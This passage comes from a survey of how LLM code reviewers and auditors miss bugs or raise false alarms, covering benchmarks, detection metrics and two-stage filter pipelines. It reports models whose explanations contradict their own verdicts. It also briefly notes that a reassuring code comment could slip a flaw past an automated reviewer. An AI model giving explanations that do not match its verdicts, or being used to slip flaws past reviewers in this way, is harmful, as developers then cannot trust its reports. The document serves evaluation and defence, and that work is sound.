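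Sensitivity depends heavily on the bugs as well as on the model. In a separate experiment, Dong inserted faults into 92 correct programs, and Terra flagged 90 of the altered programs and 11 of the originals, for a d′ of about 3.2. The d′ was only 0.47 on bugs that Haiku had made by itself and the visible tests had missed. Part of the gap may come from the problems, since the two sets had none in common. Still, a model's d′ on planted bugs is a poor guide to how well it will detect natural ones, and two models' values are comparable only if both were tested on the same programs.

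### Models that reject correct code

The models that Jin and Chen tested rejected programs more readily than Terra and Sonnet did. The researchers assembled more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct program and a version containing a known fault. Five models judged from the description alone whether each program met its requirement. One prompt required only a yes or no, another also required an explanation, and the fullest required both an explanation and a corrected program.

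These are the results for three of the models on the 164 tasks from HumanEval, converted so that "positive" means a bug:

| Model | Prompt | Recall | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yes or no | 91.5% | 25.6% | 2.03 | −0.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Fullest | 94.5% | 34.1% | 2.01 | −0.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes or no | 97.6% | 26.2% | 2.61 | −0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Fullest | 99.4% | 36.0% | 2.86 | −1.07 |
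| GPT-4o | Yes or no | 97.6% | 26.2% | 2.61 | −0.67 |
| GPT-4o | Fullest | 100% | 73.2% | n/a | n/a |

The fullest prompt made all three models readier to reject a program. For Gemini, almost the whole effect was a change of threshold. With this prompt, GPT-4o caught every bug but rejected nearly three quarters of the correct programs. Its d′ has no finite value at 100% recall, because z(100%) is infinite. The usual remedy is to add half a case to each count, which gives GPT-4o a d′ of about 2.1 with the fullest prompt and 2.6 with the simplest. The 2.1 depends heavily on the half of a missed bug that this correction adds.

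Whether the stricter prompts are worse depends on how much harm a missed bug does. On MBPP, a larger set of short Python problems, asking GPT-4o for an explanation cut its missed bugs from 19 to none and raised its false alarms from 184 to about 380, or about 10 extra false alarms for each extra bug found. Half the programs in this test were buggy. Most real projects have a smaller share, so the ratio would be higher. If a fifth of programs were buggy, the same rates would mean about 41 extra false alarms per bug. That could still be worthwhile for a serious bug if software or a patient reviewer handled the alarms.

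Longer prompts can make models report more bugs or fewer. When Mistral Small 3.1 had to explain its verdicts on HumanEval, the share of correct programs it rejected fell from 35.9% to 31.1%, and its recall fell from 93.3% to 85.4%.

A prompt can also improve both properties if it corrects a misunderstanding. In another part of his study, Dong had Terra audit scientific programs in which each function carried out one step of a larger problem. When the task described the whole problem, Terra flagged 68.7% of the correct functions, sometimes because they did not solve all of it. After Dong reworded the task to ask for the single step, the false alarm rate fell to 36.0%, recall fell from 87.7% to 72.8%, and d′ rose from about 0.67 to 0.97.

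Jin and Chen also classified the models' 4,190 reasons for rejecting correct code. Almost half were claims of a logic error, often without an input that would demonstrate it. Another 14% relied on requirements that were not in the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

The models' explanations sometimes contradicted their verdicts. This happened 61 times with GPT-4o, and in 93% of those cases it rejected the code but gave an explanation that supported it. It happened 147 times with Gemini, and in 88% of those cases it accepted the code but described a defect. A pipeline that searches Gemini's explanations for defects would therefore have a different trade-off between missed bugs and false alarms from one that reads only its verdicts.

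Asking a model for a corrected program has the advantage that the correction can be tested. Jin and Chen ran the original and the correction on the same tests, and overturned the model's rejection if the original passed and the correction either behaved the same way or failed. GPT-4o's false alarm rate on HumanEval fell from 70.7% to 23.2%, while its recall fell from 100% to 98.2%. The improvement came from the new evidence the tests provided, not from a change in the threshold for reporting a bug. But the tests included the benchmark's own, which were written for these tasks, so a team without such good tests should expect a smaller improvement.

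### Similar F1 scores, very different misses

Reviews of pull requests usually lack a count of correct items, so d′ is unavailable and researchers often rank checkers by F1 instead. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenCodeReview*, do this for a reviewer built mainly at the Chinese company Alibaba. OpenCodeReview examines each changed file separately and then removes comments that the changed lines contradict. The researchers compared it with the review commands in two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on 200 pull requests with 1,505 known issues. Half of their twelve combinations of system and model are enough to show the spread:

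| Model | System | Comments | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenCodeReview | 889 | 20.0% | 33.9% | 25.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 5,980 | 28.9% | 7.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OpenCodeReview | 465 | 11.7% | 37.8% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 1,200 | 12.7% | 15.9% | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenCodeReview | 728 | 15.5% | 32.1% | 21.0% |
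| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 266 | 4.9% | 27.8% | 8.4% |

With GPT-5.5, OpenCodeReview beat Codex on both recall and precision, so it would be the better choice for almost any costs of misses and false alarms. With Claude Opus 4.6, OpenCodeReview's F1 is more than twice Claude Code's, but Claude Code found 435 of the known issues and OpenCodeReview found 301. Claude Code also made 4,957 more comments that matched no known issue, or about 37 for each of the 134 additional issues it found. If a miss costs more than 37 times as much as a false alarm, Claude Code is the better choice despite its lower F1. At the costs used earlier, $5,000 per miss and $25 per false alarm, a miss costs 200 times as much.

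This calculation favors Claude Code by assuming that people read all 5,980 comments carefully. Claude Code would lose its advantage if developers acted on its correct comments at less than 69% of the rate at which they acted on OpenCodeReview's. But some of the unmatched comments may describe real problems that are missing from the reference set.

The reference set comes from *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which reports an even clearer case. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked through Claude Code, its F1 was 16.1% and its recall was 10.1%. When it saw only the change and its description, its F1 was 14.5% and its recall was 42.9%. The F1 scores are close, even though the model found about four times as many issues in the second setting.

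F1 can hide this because it counts a missed bug and a false alarm as equal errors. It can be written as

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN),

where FP and FN have the same weight. The paper *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?* (2024) makes this objection and proposes a score with an explicit ratio between the two costs.

Although F1 uses equal weights, the tradeoff it implies between missed bugs and false alarms changes with the checker's score. F1 is twice the number of correct reports, divided by the number of reports plus the number of real bugs. Adding a report with probability p of being correct adds 2p to the expected numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it improves F1 roughly when p is greater than half the current F1. For a checker with an F1 of 25%, the break-even probability is 12.5%, as if a miss were seven times as bad as a false alarm. For a checker with an F1 of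 80%, it is 40%, as if a miss were one and a half times as bad. The harm a bug does to users is unrelated to the checker's score, so the threshold for reporting it should not depend on that score.

Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020), in *An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure*, note that F1 averages two different kinds of probability and that the result is not a probability. F1 also ignores correct code that the checker passes. That may suit a search engine, whose users don't care how many irrelevant pages it left out, but a team that checks code needs to know how much correct code will pass. Hand and his colleagues advise matching the measure to the objective. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, goes further and considers F1 unsuitable for most purposes.

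Youden's index, recall minus the false alarm rate, avoids some of these problems, since a checker that flags everything scores zero. *AEGIS* (2026) uses an equivalent score on pairs made up of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. It takes the share of pairs that the checker judges correctly and subtracts the share that it gets exactly backwards. This is still only one way of weighting the errors, and it too may not match how much each kind of error matters to a team.

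### Making a fair comparison

A fair comparison tests every model on the same buggy and correct programs, with the same number of readings and, where possible, the same sampling settings, and measures which model catches more bugs at the same false alarm rate. Ding and colleagues scored vulnerability detectors this way, by the share of vulnerable functions they missed while the false alarm rate stayed under a cap. Under that cap, one model with good accuracy and F1 scores missed 81.77% of the vulnerable functions. *From Generalist to Specialist* (2024) notes that the cap can be adjusted to what a particular application tolerates.

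To find each model's recall at the cap, a team needs results at several settings. It can ask the model for a probability that each program is buggy and vary the cutoff, or run the model with prompts that range from "report only what you are certain of" to "report anything suspicious". Severity grades are a poor substitute because they can leave wide gaps between results. In Dong's data, Sonnet has no result between false alarm rates of 3.3% and 34.0%, and Terra's rate of 16.0% falls in that range. Dong concludes that the models would have to read the programs again under graded instructions.

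Plotting recall against the false alarm rate makes the results easy to compare. A setting above and to the left of another catches more bugs and raises fewer false alarms. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, developed a method for cases where it is uncertain how bad a missed bug is compared with a false alarm. The method draws the tightest outward-bulging line around all the points. Any setting beneath the line can be ignored, because some mixture of the settings on the line does better.

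Mixing settings can also let us compare two models at the same false alarm rate. If Sonnet's findings of any kind counted, but each flagged program were reported with a probability of only 47%, Sonnet would have an expected false alarm rate of 16.0% and an expected recall of 27.8%. Terra's recall at that false alarm rate was 30.0%. The apparent gap in recall between the two models shrinks from 26.4 points to about two, which is far too small to rank them on 110 buggy programs.

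Once the points are on the chart, the costs determine which to use. If p is the share of programs that are buggy, the cheapest setting is the one with the highest value of

recall − (1 − p)/p × C_alarm/C_miss × false alarm rate.

Suppose a fifth of the programs are buggy. If a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, Astra's setting is the best in the CrossAudit table. If a miss is five times as bad, Sonnet with all findings counted is slightly ahead of Terra with the added instruction. If it is 200 times as bad, having someone examine every program would be better than relying on any of these auditors, assuming that the examination finds the bug.

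For whole repositories and pull requests, where nobody can count the correct items, a team can hold the number of reports constant instead. Recall@5 does this by allowing every checker five comments per pull request. Recall then depends on which problems a checker puts first, and a model gains nothing by reporting more.

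## How many bugs current models miss, and which ones

How many bugs a checker misses depends on how much code it has to search and how specific its instructions are. In three studies from 2026, the lowest miss rate was 79% of known bugs for audits of whole repositories for any kind of fault. It was about 28% both for reviews of single changes and for searches of large projects where the prompt named the type of vulnerability. In a large project, most of the bugs a checker misses are in code it never examined, whereas in a single change it usually opens the right file but fails to recognise the bug.

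### Auditing a whole repository

The lowest figures come from PROBE, the benchmark of 20 frozen repositories and 2,457 bugs that maintainers later fixed. When Paina and colleagues told a single agent to audit an entire repository, GPT-5.6 Luna reported only 65 findings across all 20 repositories and Claude Sonnet 5 reported 86, both with a recall below 1%. The researchers therefore divided the files into 740 groups and started a new session for each. Every session received the full text of its files, a description of the project and notes on which functions call which, and the agent could open any other file.

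Even then, the agents missed most of the bugs. These are some of the results:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Findings | Recall | Precision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 8,285 | 20.8% | 6.7% | $1,185 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Extra high | 6,636 | 17.3% | 7.1% | $131 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | High | 8,372 | 15.9% | 4.8% | $164 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | High | 5,019 | 15.2% | 8.1% | $73 |
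| GPT-5.4 | Medium | 4,204 | 11.0% | 6.9% | $655 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Medium | 3,472 | 7.9% | 5.8% | $421 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Low | 2,027 | 5.3% | 6.5% | $8 |

Recall correlated strongly with the number of findings (0.94). From Luna's lowest effort setting to its highest, recall and the number of findings both roughly tripled, while precision hardly changed. If Luna had only lowered its threshold for reporting, precision would normally have fallen, so it probably used the extra effort to search longer, with about the same success rate.

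Recall remains low even after allowing for errors in the reference set or pooling several runs. About 12% of the reference set is mistaken, and discounting that part would raise the best recall to about 24% at most. Pooling five runs of Muse Spark raised its recall to 26.7%. Most configurations ran only once, but for the two models that ran repeatedly, recall had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. PROBE covers only repositories of at most 200,000 lines written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. These languages manage memory automatically, so the results don't measure how well models find the memory errors common in C.

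### Real bugs that maintainers did not fix

Most of the reports that matched nothing in the reference set seem to describe real bugs, so a precision of 8% here does not mean that 92% of the reports were false alarms. Paina and colleagues had a panel of LLM judges examine 100 findings from each of nine models and try to write a demonstration of each bug. The panel confirmed about 85% of the findings, including 84% of the unmatched ones. The confirmed share was 64% to 73% for Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Muse Spark, and 89% to 95% for the other models.

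These percentages exclude findings that the panel could not settle. A person graded 180 findings without seeing the panel's verdicts. The person and the panel both reached a conclusion on 131 of them, and agreed on 93% of those. At least one of the two could not decide on the other 49, so the true share of real bugs is less certain than the 85% figure makes it look.

Precision on PROBE also has a ceiling well below 100%, because maintainers had not finished fixing the old bugs when the 18 months ended. From the pace of fixes, the researchers estimated that maintainers would fix between 5,200 and 5,900 of the bugs within five years, and between 7,200 and 9,400 within ten. If a perfect checker reported only those bugs, 2,457 of its reports would match the reference set. Its precision would be at most 2,457 / 5,200, or 47%, and could be as low as 2,457 / 9,400, or 26%. A horizon longer than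 ten years would lower the ceiling further. Even 26% is three times the best precision that any agent reached.

Waiting longer would therefore not close the gap. If the agents' precision grew in line with the pool of fixed bugs, only 21% to 27% of their findings would match a fix after ten years. More than two thirds of the real bugs they report would still be in the code.

The agents evidently find different bugs from the ones maintainers fix. Paina and colleagues sorted both sets into 33 types, and these show some of the largest differences:

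| Type of bug | Share of maintainers' fixes | Share of agents' findings |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| Unhandled degenerate value | 9.1% | 13.9% |
| Incorrect regular expression | 1.9% | 4.7% |
| Missing branch for a supported kind of input | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Missing entry in a lookup table | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| Incorrect public type declaration | 4.5% | 1.1% |
| Advertised feature not implemented | 4.7% | 2.6% |

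Agents do well on faults visible in the code itself, such as a reversed comparison. They also notice some omissions, mainly ones that could occur in any program, such as a function that fails on an empty list. A checker can notice that a table lacks an entry only if it knows what the particular project is meant to support. Maintainers often learn that from a user whose input did not work.

The bugs maintainers found are also harder to find by reading the code. About 11% of them appear only in a specific environment, compared with 5% of the agents' findings, and 4% are noticeable only when somebody looks at the output, compared with under 1% of the agents'.

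Changing the model would recover few of the missed bugs. Luna audited the repositories repeatedly, and Paina and colleagues compared the reference bugs found in nine of those runs with the ones other models found. Another model had an 87% chance of finding a bug that all nine Luna runs had found, but a 5% chance of finding one that none of them had found.

How much this matters depends on what a team wants from an audit. An agent that reports a bug maintainers have left alone could be useful, since they may not have noticed it. But a team that wants to find the bugs its users will complain about next year should expect an agent to miss about four in five of them.

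### Reviewing a single change

Agents do much better when they review one pull request. Yang and colleagues ran ten models on the 1,000 open-source tasks in CRBugBench, half with bugs that human reviewers caught before merging and half with bugs that people discovered later. Every model ran in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool with its standard review prompt. The best, Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs within its first five comments, while Claude Opus 4.6, which is five months older, caught 47.7%.

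| Model | Comments per review | Caught by first comment | Caught by first five | First five, bugs found before merging | First five, bugs found after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.3 | 42.3% | 71.9% | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.8 | 38.8% | 58.3% | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 36.6% | 57.3% | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.1 | 36.8% | 55.9% | 63.9% | 47.8% |
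| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3 | 36.2% | 47.7% | 59.1% | 36.4% |

Part of the improvement comes from writing more comments. If only the first comment counts, the gain from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 shrinks from 24 points to 6. Opus 4.6 rarely used all five comments it was allowed, whereas Opus 5 usually did. A prompt that asked Opus 4.8 for more comprehensive reviews also raised its recall by about six points. CRBugBench doesn't count false alarms, so it can't show how many of the additional comments were wrong.

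Every model did worse on the bugs that people found after merging. Human reviewers had missed all of these bugs, so they matter most for judging whether an agent adds anything to human review. Human reviewers caught half the bugs in this benchmark by design, and adding Opus 5 raises the share caught to 82.1%.

On the private company code, which comes from two repositories, recall fell by up to 25.5 points. One reason is that a reviewer could see 46.1% of the open-source bugs from the changed lines alone, but only 22.8% of the company's. Yang and colleagues estimate that this accounts for about a fifth of the drop. The rest may come from the size of the repositories, which average more than 100,000 source files, and from conventions that an outsider would not know. Training data may also have helped the models on the open-source code.

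The researchers then used a regression to separate the conditions that go with success and failure. It gives odds ratios, which state how the odds of catching a bug change with one condition while the others stay the same:

| Condition | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Bug visible in the changed lines | 2.62 |
| High or critical severity | 1.91 |
| Each additional kind of file in the change | 0.80 |
| Larger change (one standard deviation, on a log scale) | 0.59 |
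| Change intended to fix another bug | 0.52 |
| Usability bug rather than a functional one | 0.45 |

An odds ratio of 0.52 would lower a 72% chance of catching a bug to 57%. Bug fixes may be harder to review because the agent checks whether the fix works and overlooks what else it breaks. Repository size had no detectable effect once the regression controlled for the size of the change. These are associations, so splitting a large change into smaller ones might help less than the figures imply.

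### Why recall is so much higher on single changes

The choice of models does not explain the gap between the two benchmarks. At the same effort setting, GPT-5.6 Luna caught 56% of the known bugs in CRBugBench and 17% in PROBE. Luna wrote reports at a similar rate in both, with 3.1 comments per known bug in CRBugBench and 2.7 findings per known bug in PROBE, so the gap is not simply due to more reports on single changes.

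The amount of code is part of the explanation. The median change in CRBugBench adds or removes 189 lines, while the average session in PROBE covered about 1,500 lines. A pull request also points the agent to the lines that introduced the bug, whereas in an audit any line could contain it.

A pull request also comes with a title and a description, so the agent can check whether the code does what the author intended. An agent auditing old code has to infer the intention, which is especially hard when the bug is a missing feature.

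PROBE and CRBugBench also contain different kinds of bugs. Review, testing and some use had presumably removed the most obvious bugs from PROBE's code by the snapshot date. CRBugBench leaves out many bugs caused by missing code, because Yang and colleagues traced bugs discovered after merging through the existing lines that each fix changed, and a fix that only adds a missing branch changes none. Adding a missing branch is the most common kind of maintainers' fix in PROBE, and agents rarely find missing branches.

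A recall of 72% on pull requests therefore does not predict how many bugs the same agent would find in an existing codebase. This also suggests that teams should review code when it changes, because finding the same bug later is much harder.

### Known vulnerabilities in large projects

Knowing which kind of bug to look for makes a large search easier. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven tools on 265 known vulnerabilities of eight types, 110 in C and C++ projects and 155 in Java projects. A tool got credit only if it reported the vulnerable place in the code.

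Two of the tools were general coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five were specialised systems that combine an LLM with a fixed analysis procedure, and four were traditional static analysers. Claude Code found 72% of the vulnerabilities and Codex found 62%. CodeQL, a traditional analyser that searches code with logical queries, found 14%.

| Type of vulnerability | Cases | Codex | Claude Code | Best specialised LLM tool | Best traditional analyser |
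|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory leak (C/C++) | 50 | 68% | 80% | 0% | 6% |
| Use of memory after its release (C/C++) | 25 | 40% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Use of a null pointer (C/C++) | 35 | 63% | 46% | 6% | 34% |
| Access to files outside the permitted folder (Java) | 49 | 76% | 90% | 47% | 33% |
| Injected system command (Java) | 11 | 18% | 45% | 9% | 18% |
| Script injected into a web page (Java) | 28 | 50% | 64% | 18% | 4% |
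| Injected program code (Java) | 17 | 41% | 88% | 24% | 12% |
| Resource never closed (Java) | 50 | 78% | 90% | 66% | 10% |

The specialised tools in the table also ran on GPT-5.4, so their low recall does not come from a weaker model. RepoAudit found 2 of the 110 C and C++ vulnerabilities, while Codex, using the same model, found 66. RepoAudit starts from a fixed list of common functions and asks the model to describe program paths in a set format, which other software then tries to parse. If a project uses functions that are not on the list, the model never judges them. IRIS, a specialised tool for Java, did better because it goes through all the functions a project defines or imports.

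The vulnerabilities came from published benchmarks, so the training data may have included them and inflated the agents' recall. Li and colleagues also ran the tools on 24 current projects, where nobody knows how many vulnerabilities there are. Claude Code, which had higher recall on the known vulnerabilities, made 131 reports, of which 103 were false alarms and 28 were real. Codex made 44 reports, of which 9 were false alarms and 35 were real. However, Codex sorted the reports into real and false ones, including its own. People checked 621 of its labels across all the tools and agreed with 94%.

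### Bugs in places the checker never examined

A checker can miss a bug because it never looked at the relevant code or because it looked and failed to recognize the bug. In Yang and colleagues' tests of six leading models, the agent opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs, commented on that file in 80.2%, and identified the bug in 56.2%. Of the runs that missed the bug, the agent never opened the file in about 10%, opened it but reported nothing in it in 35%, and reported something else in it in 55%. The agent may have opened some files without reading the faulty lines, so the share of missed bugs it never examined could be higher than 10%.

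In large C and C++ projects, by contrast, Codex missed 44 vulnerabilities and Claude Code missed 45. Li and colleagues attribute 40 of each agent's misses to two causes. Either the agent failed to identify a function that mattered, such as one that allocates memory, or it identified the function but did not check the place where the code misused it.

One of these misses was a memory leak in the Linux kernel. A function reserves memory for a message by calling nlmsg_new, then returns from one branch without releasing that memory. Codex and Claude Code both searched the file for functions that reserve memory, but neither picked out nlmsg_new, which is specific to the kernel, so neither considered whether the code releases the memory. The file has more than 17,000 lines, and the vulnerabilities the agents missed tended to be in longer files than those they found. IRIS and INFERROI, another specialised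 Java tool, analyse a compact map of the program instead of the full text, and file length made little difference to them.

To test how much this lack of knowledge mattered, Li and colleagues gave the tools a list of the project's functions for reserving and releasing memory and repeated the search for the 50 leaks:

| Tool | Recall without the list | Recall with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 68% | 90% |
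| Claude Code | 80% | 96% |
| CodeQL | 6% | 56% |
| RepoAudit | 0% | 48% |

When the researchers gave the agents a complete and accurate list of functions to follow, Codex's misses fell from 16 to 5 and Claude Code's from 10 to 2. With the list, the agents could usually work out whether the code released the memory. A team would have to compile its own list, though, and a longer list of suspicious functions might lead to more false alarms.

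A model can skip code even within a single function. *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes BugStone, a system that turns a past bug fix into a rule and searches the Linux kernel for other places that break it. BugStone gives the model the rule and a single piece of code to check against it. With Meta's Llama 4, recall was 88% for rules that require a check on a function's result and 83% for rules that require the code to release something on every path that handles an error. Most misses were in long pieces of code, where the model checked some paths or calls and skipped others, despite instructions to go line by line.

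### Bugs that the checker examined and cleared

Models miss bugs even in short programs, where finding the relevant code is not the problem. Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, tested 14 models on C programs of at most 400 lines. Each of the 500 questions was about one property, such as whether the program always terminates or uses memory safely, and in half of them the program violated the property. In one run of all 14 models, they missed a bug 1,069 times in total and raised 148 false alarms.

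Recall varied a lot between models. Claude Opus 4.7 had a recall of 92.0% and a false alarm rate of 1.7%, but its recall fell to 82.8% on programs of more than 100 lines. Mistral Large 3 had a similar false alarm rate, 2.2%, but its recall was only 50.2%, and it fell to 12.5% on the longer programs. Most of the models tested answered without their extended reasoning mode, so they might do better in normal use.

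Mistral's overall figures correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.0 and a threshold (c) of about 1.0, so it distinguished buggy programs from correct ones fairly well but reported bugs very conservatively. With the same sensitivity and a neutral threshold, it would catch about 84% of the bugs and flag 16% of the correct programs. Jin and Chen's models, which judged programs against a written requirement, tended to report bugs too readily, so the threshold may depend on the question as well as the model.

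Bayer and colleagues sorted the 1,069 missed bugs by cause:

- In 44% of cases, the model overlooked the input or the order of events that triggers the bug.
- In 27%, it described the faulty mechanism correctly and then dismissed it, often by arguing that the program would work in practice.
- In 19%, it made a mistake in logic or arithmetic.
- In 8%, it confused what can happen with what must happen, mostly in questions about termination.

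The shares are approximate because Claude Opus 4.7, one of the models under test, did the sorting, and people reviewed only some of the answers. Prompting a model to report doubtful findings could recover bugs that it noticed and dismissed, but would do little for bugs whose triggers it never considered.

One of the test programs starts with any positive whole number and keeps subtracting 2 until it reaches 0. It stops if the starting number is even. An odd number goes down to 1, and the next subtraction wraps around to the largest number the variable can hold, which is also odd, so the program never reaches 0 and never stops. Mistral Large 3's answer mentioned the wraparound but ended with the wrong conclusion that the sequence must eventually reach 0.

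Control flow, the order in which a program's steps run, causes similar mistakes in real projects. Li and colleagues describe a memory leak that Claude Code missed in the image-processing program ImageMagick. A function that handles Photoshop files reserves memory for a buffer at line 2770 and releases it at line 2831, but it can return early at line 2785. C does not release such memory automatically, so returning early leaks the buffer. Claude Code judged the path safe because of the release at line 2831, which the early return skips. All three lines are close together, so the agent had the information it needed to find the leak.

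Wu and colleagues found a related weakness. If a program reserves memory only under certain conditions, it should release the memory only under those conditions, and the model often failed to match the two. In a few other cases, the model made an assumption about how a function behaved and wrongly decided that the rule did not apply.

Agents that review code by reading it have to predict what the code will do, and models are unreliable at this beyond a single function. Taherkhani, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?*, asked five models 480 questions about what happens when particular tests run in 12 Python repositories. The models could open files but could not run anything. GPT-5.4 did best, with 37.7% of its answers exactly right:

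| Question about a single test | GPT-5.4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Which lines run within one function | 70% |
| Which errors occur and where the program handles them | 64% |
| What values the variables hold | 48% |
| Which path the program takes across several functions | 26% |
| Which assignment supplied each value that the program used | 7% |

In a question about the mathematics library SymPy, the correct answer was a list of 44 links between places that set a variable and places that use it. GPT-5.4 listed 260 because it also traced helper functions that the question did not cover. In other cases, models followed the right path but gave a value from an earlier pass through a loop.

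The scoring was strict, since one wrong item made a long list count as wrong. But when Taherkhani and colleagues inspected 299 of GPT-5.4's wrong answers, only 7% were near misses or differences of format. A reviewer seldom needs the complete list to find a bug, so these scores aren't a direct measure of missed bugs, but they are consistent with the finding that agents miss more bugs when the cause lies outside the changed lines. They also suggest that review agents, which mostly read and search, should run code more often.

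Models may miss bugs even when given the exact rules of a programming language. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026), models received formal rules and had to decide whether a program broke one of them, for instance by dividing by zero. They tended to rely on what they had learned in training instead of applying the rules, and did worse on programs with a more complex structure.

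Some bugs are impossible to recognise from the code shown. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) examined why eight older models accepted wrong Java and Python functions. They attributed 37% of the cases to faults the model overlooked, such as a missing check that the description asked for. Another 32% came from not knowing about other code in the project, and 27% from ambiguous requirements. GPT-4-turbo, the best of the eight, accepted half of the wrong Java functions. It did no better on functions that used nothing else from the project, so missing context doesn't fully explain its errors. Newer models have much higher recall, but Yang and colleagues still found failures caused by not knowing how the rest of a repository, or an outside library, behaves.

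Finally, a checker may accept what the author wrote about the code. In a change to Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, a condition did not do what a comment and the pull request's description said it should, but every model Yang and colleagues examined approved it. In a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Claude Opus 5 used the faulty line as its example of correct code and looked for problems elsewhere in the file. These cases come from a close reading of 20 tasks, so nobody knows how common they are.

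Bayer and colleagues removed all comments from their test programs because a model might find the answer in them. A team reviewing real changes can't remove comments as easily, since comments and descriptions also tell the checker what the code is meant to do. But someone could write a reassuring comment to get a flaw past an automated reviewer.

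## Finding more bugs and removing false alarms without losing real ones

Many checkers first search for possible bugs, then filter out the ones they classify as false alarms. A bug reaches the developer only if the search finds it and the filter keeps it, so a team can raise recall by searching more thoroughly or by filtering out fewer real bugs. A more thorough search often takes few extra resources. Filtering is riskier, because filters that rely on a language model's classifications have dismissed between a tenth and almost half of the real bugs in recent tests.

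### The recalls of the two stages multiply

Suppose a project has 100 bugs, and the search finds 80 of them but also raises 320 false alarms. If the filter keeps 65% of the real bugs found and removes 90% of the false alarms, overall recall is 0.80 × 0.65 = 52%. Precision rises from 20% to 62% and F1 from 0.32 to 0.57, even though the filter discards 28 of the 80 bugs that the search found.

The 65% has to be the filter's recall on the bugs this search finds. The filter's recall on another set of bugs could be quite different, because a search tends to find the more obvious bugs, which the filter may also recognise more easily.

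*SBVUL* (Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues, 2026) measured both stages of a two-agent check on 200 vulnerable C and C++ functions from PrimeVul and their repaired versions. The first agent listed statements that an attacker might exploit. The second looked for evidence about each statement and marked it confirmed, ruled out or uncertain. Only confirmed statements counted as reports. The researchers compared these with 380 exploitable statements that an LLM had identified from the published fixes and two people had checked.

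| Model | Recall after the search | Share of found statements that the filter kept | Recall after the filter | False alarms removed by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 | 45.5% | 53% | 24.2% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.3% | 76% | 46.6% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56.8% | 64% | 36.6% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.8% | 86% | 56.6% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, more effort in the filter | 65.8% | 92% | 60.5% | 68% |

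Qwen's filter removed the most false alarms but lost almost half of what its search had found. Giving Opus more reasoning effort in the filter kept 15 more exploitable statements and let through only 22 more false alarms, though it cost 3.5 times as much. Even then, the filter confirmed at least one statement in 54% of the repaired functions, so it often treated repaired code as still vulnerable.

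These figures also show which stage needs work. With Opus at medium effort, the search failed to identify any exploitable statement in 47 of the 200 vulnerable functions, and the filter removed the correct statements in another 22. With Qwen, the search failed in 89 functions and the filter in another 59. A team can find out which stage missed a bug by saving the search's full list and checking whether the bug was on it.

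### Searching more thoroughly

An agent that audits a whole repository in one session stops far too early, which is why Paina and colleagues divided PROBE's code among 740 sessions. They also tested the same division with a short prompt that only listed the files, in place of the full context that each session normally received:

| Model | Method | Findings | Recall | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
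| GPT-5.6 Luna | One session per repository | 65 | 0.9% | $1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 740 sessions, short prompt | 1,826 | 5.8% | $18 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 740 sessions, full context | 2,774 | 7.6% | $15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | One session per repository | 86 | 0.6% | $94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 740 sessions, short prompt | 1,656 | 5.3% | $487 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 740 sessions, full context | 3,472 | 7.9% | $421 |

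Splitting the code accounts for most of the roughly tenfold gain. The added context raised recall further and lowered the cost, probably because the agents spent less time looking things up.

More reasoning effort usually helps too, but a different model may be a better use of the money. At its highest effort setting, Luna found 17.3% of PROBE's bugs for $131, while the larger GPT-5.6 Sol found 16.9% at medium effort for $678. In contrast, Pinzger and colleagues found that the stronger model achieved the same result for less money on a sample of 49 pairs of functions. At medium effort, Sonnet 5.5's search found an exploitable statement in 67% of vulnerable functions. Very high effort raised this to 78% but cost 4.7 times as much. Opus 5.5 reached 76% at medium effort, for 41% of what Sonnet cost at very high effort. Qwen's search took almost four times as long with reasoning switched on and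 found no more.

For reviews of single changes, the best value came from a new prompt. The standard review prompt in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool encourages a model to report only important findings. Yang and colleagues replaced it with one that asked for comprehensive findings, and also tried several ways of using more than one agent. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Sol on CRBugBench, averaged over bugs that people found before and after merging:

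| Method | Bugs caught by the first five comments | Comments per review | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
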